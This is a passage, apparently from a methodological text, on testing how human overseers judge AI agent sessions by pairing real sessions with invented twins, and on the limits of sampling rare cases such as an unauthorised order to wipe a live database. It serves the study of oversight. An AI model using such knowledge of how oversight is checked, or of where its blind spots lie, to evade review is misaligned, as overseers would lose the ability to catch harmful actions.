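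The company should also compare how much a given detail changes the verdicts on real sessions and on their twins. If removing the backup raises the rejection rate by 30 percentage points in both groups, overseers give the backup the same weight in both. This comparison takes many more pairs than a comparison of overall rates. The writer of the twins must not know the verdicts on the real sessions, or they may slant the twins to match.

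The test can include only situations that occur often enough to sample. A random sample of 155 sessions will probably not include one in which someone who may lack the authority orders a live database wiped. The company could search its logs for such orders and add them, but an overseer's verdict could not affect a deletion that has already happened. For these cases, the company would have to assume that overseers treat a rare invented order much as they treat the common invented sessions it was able to check.
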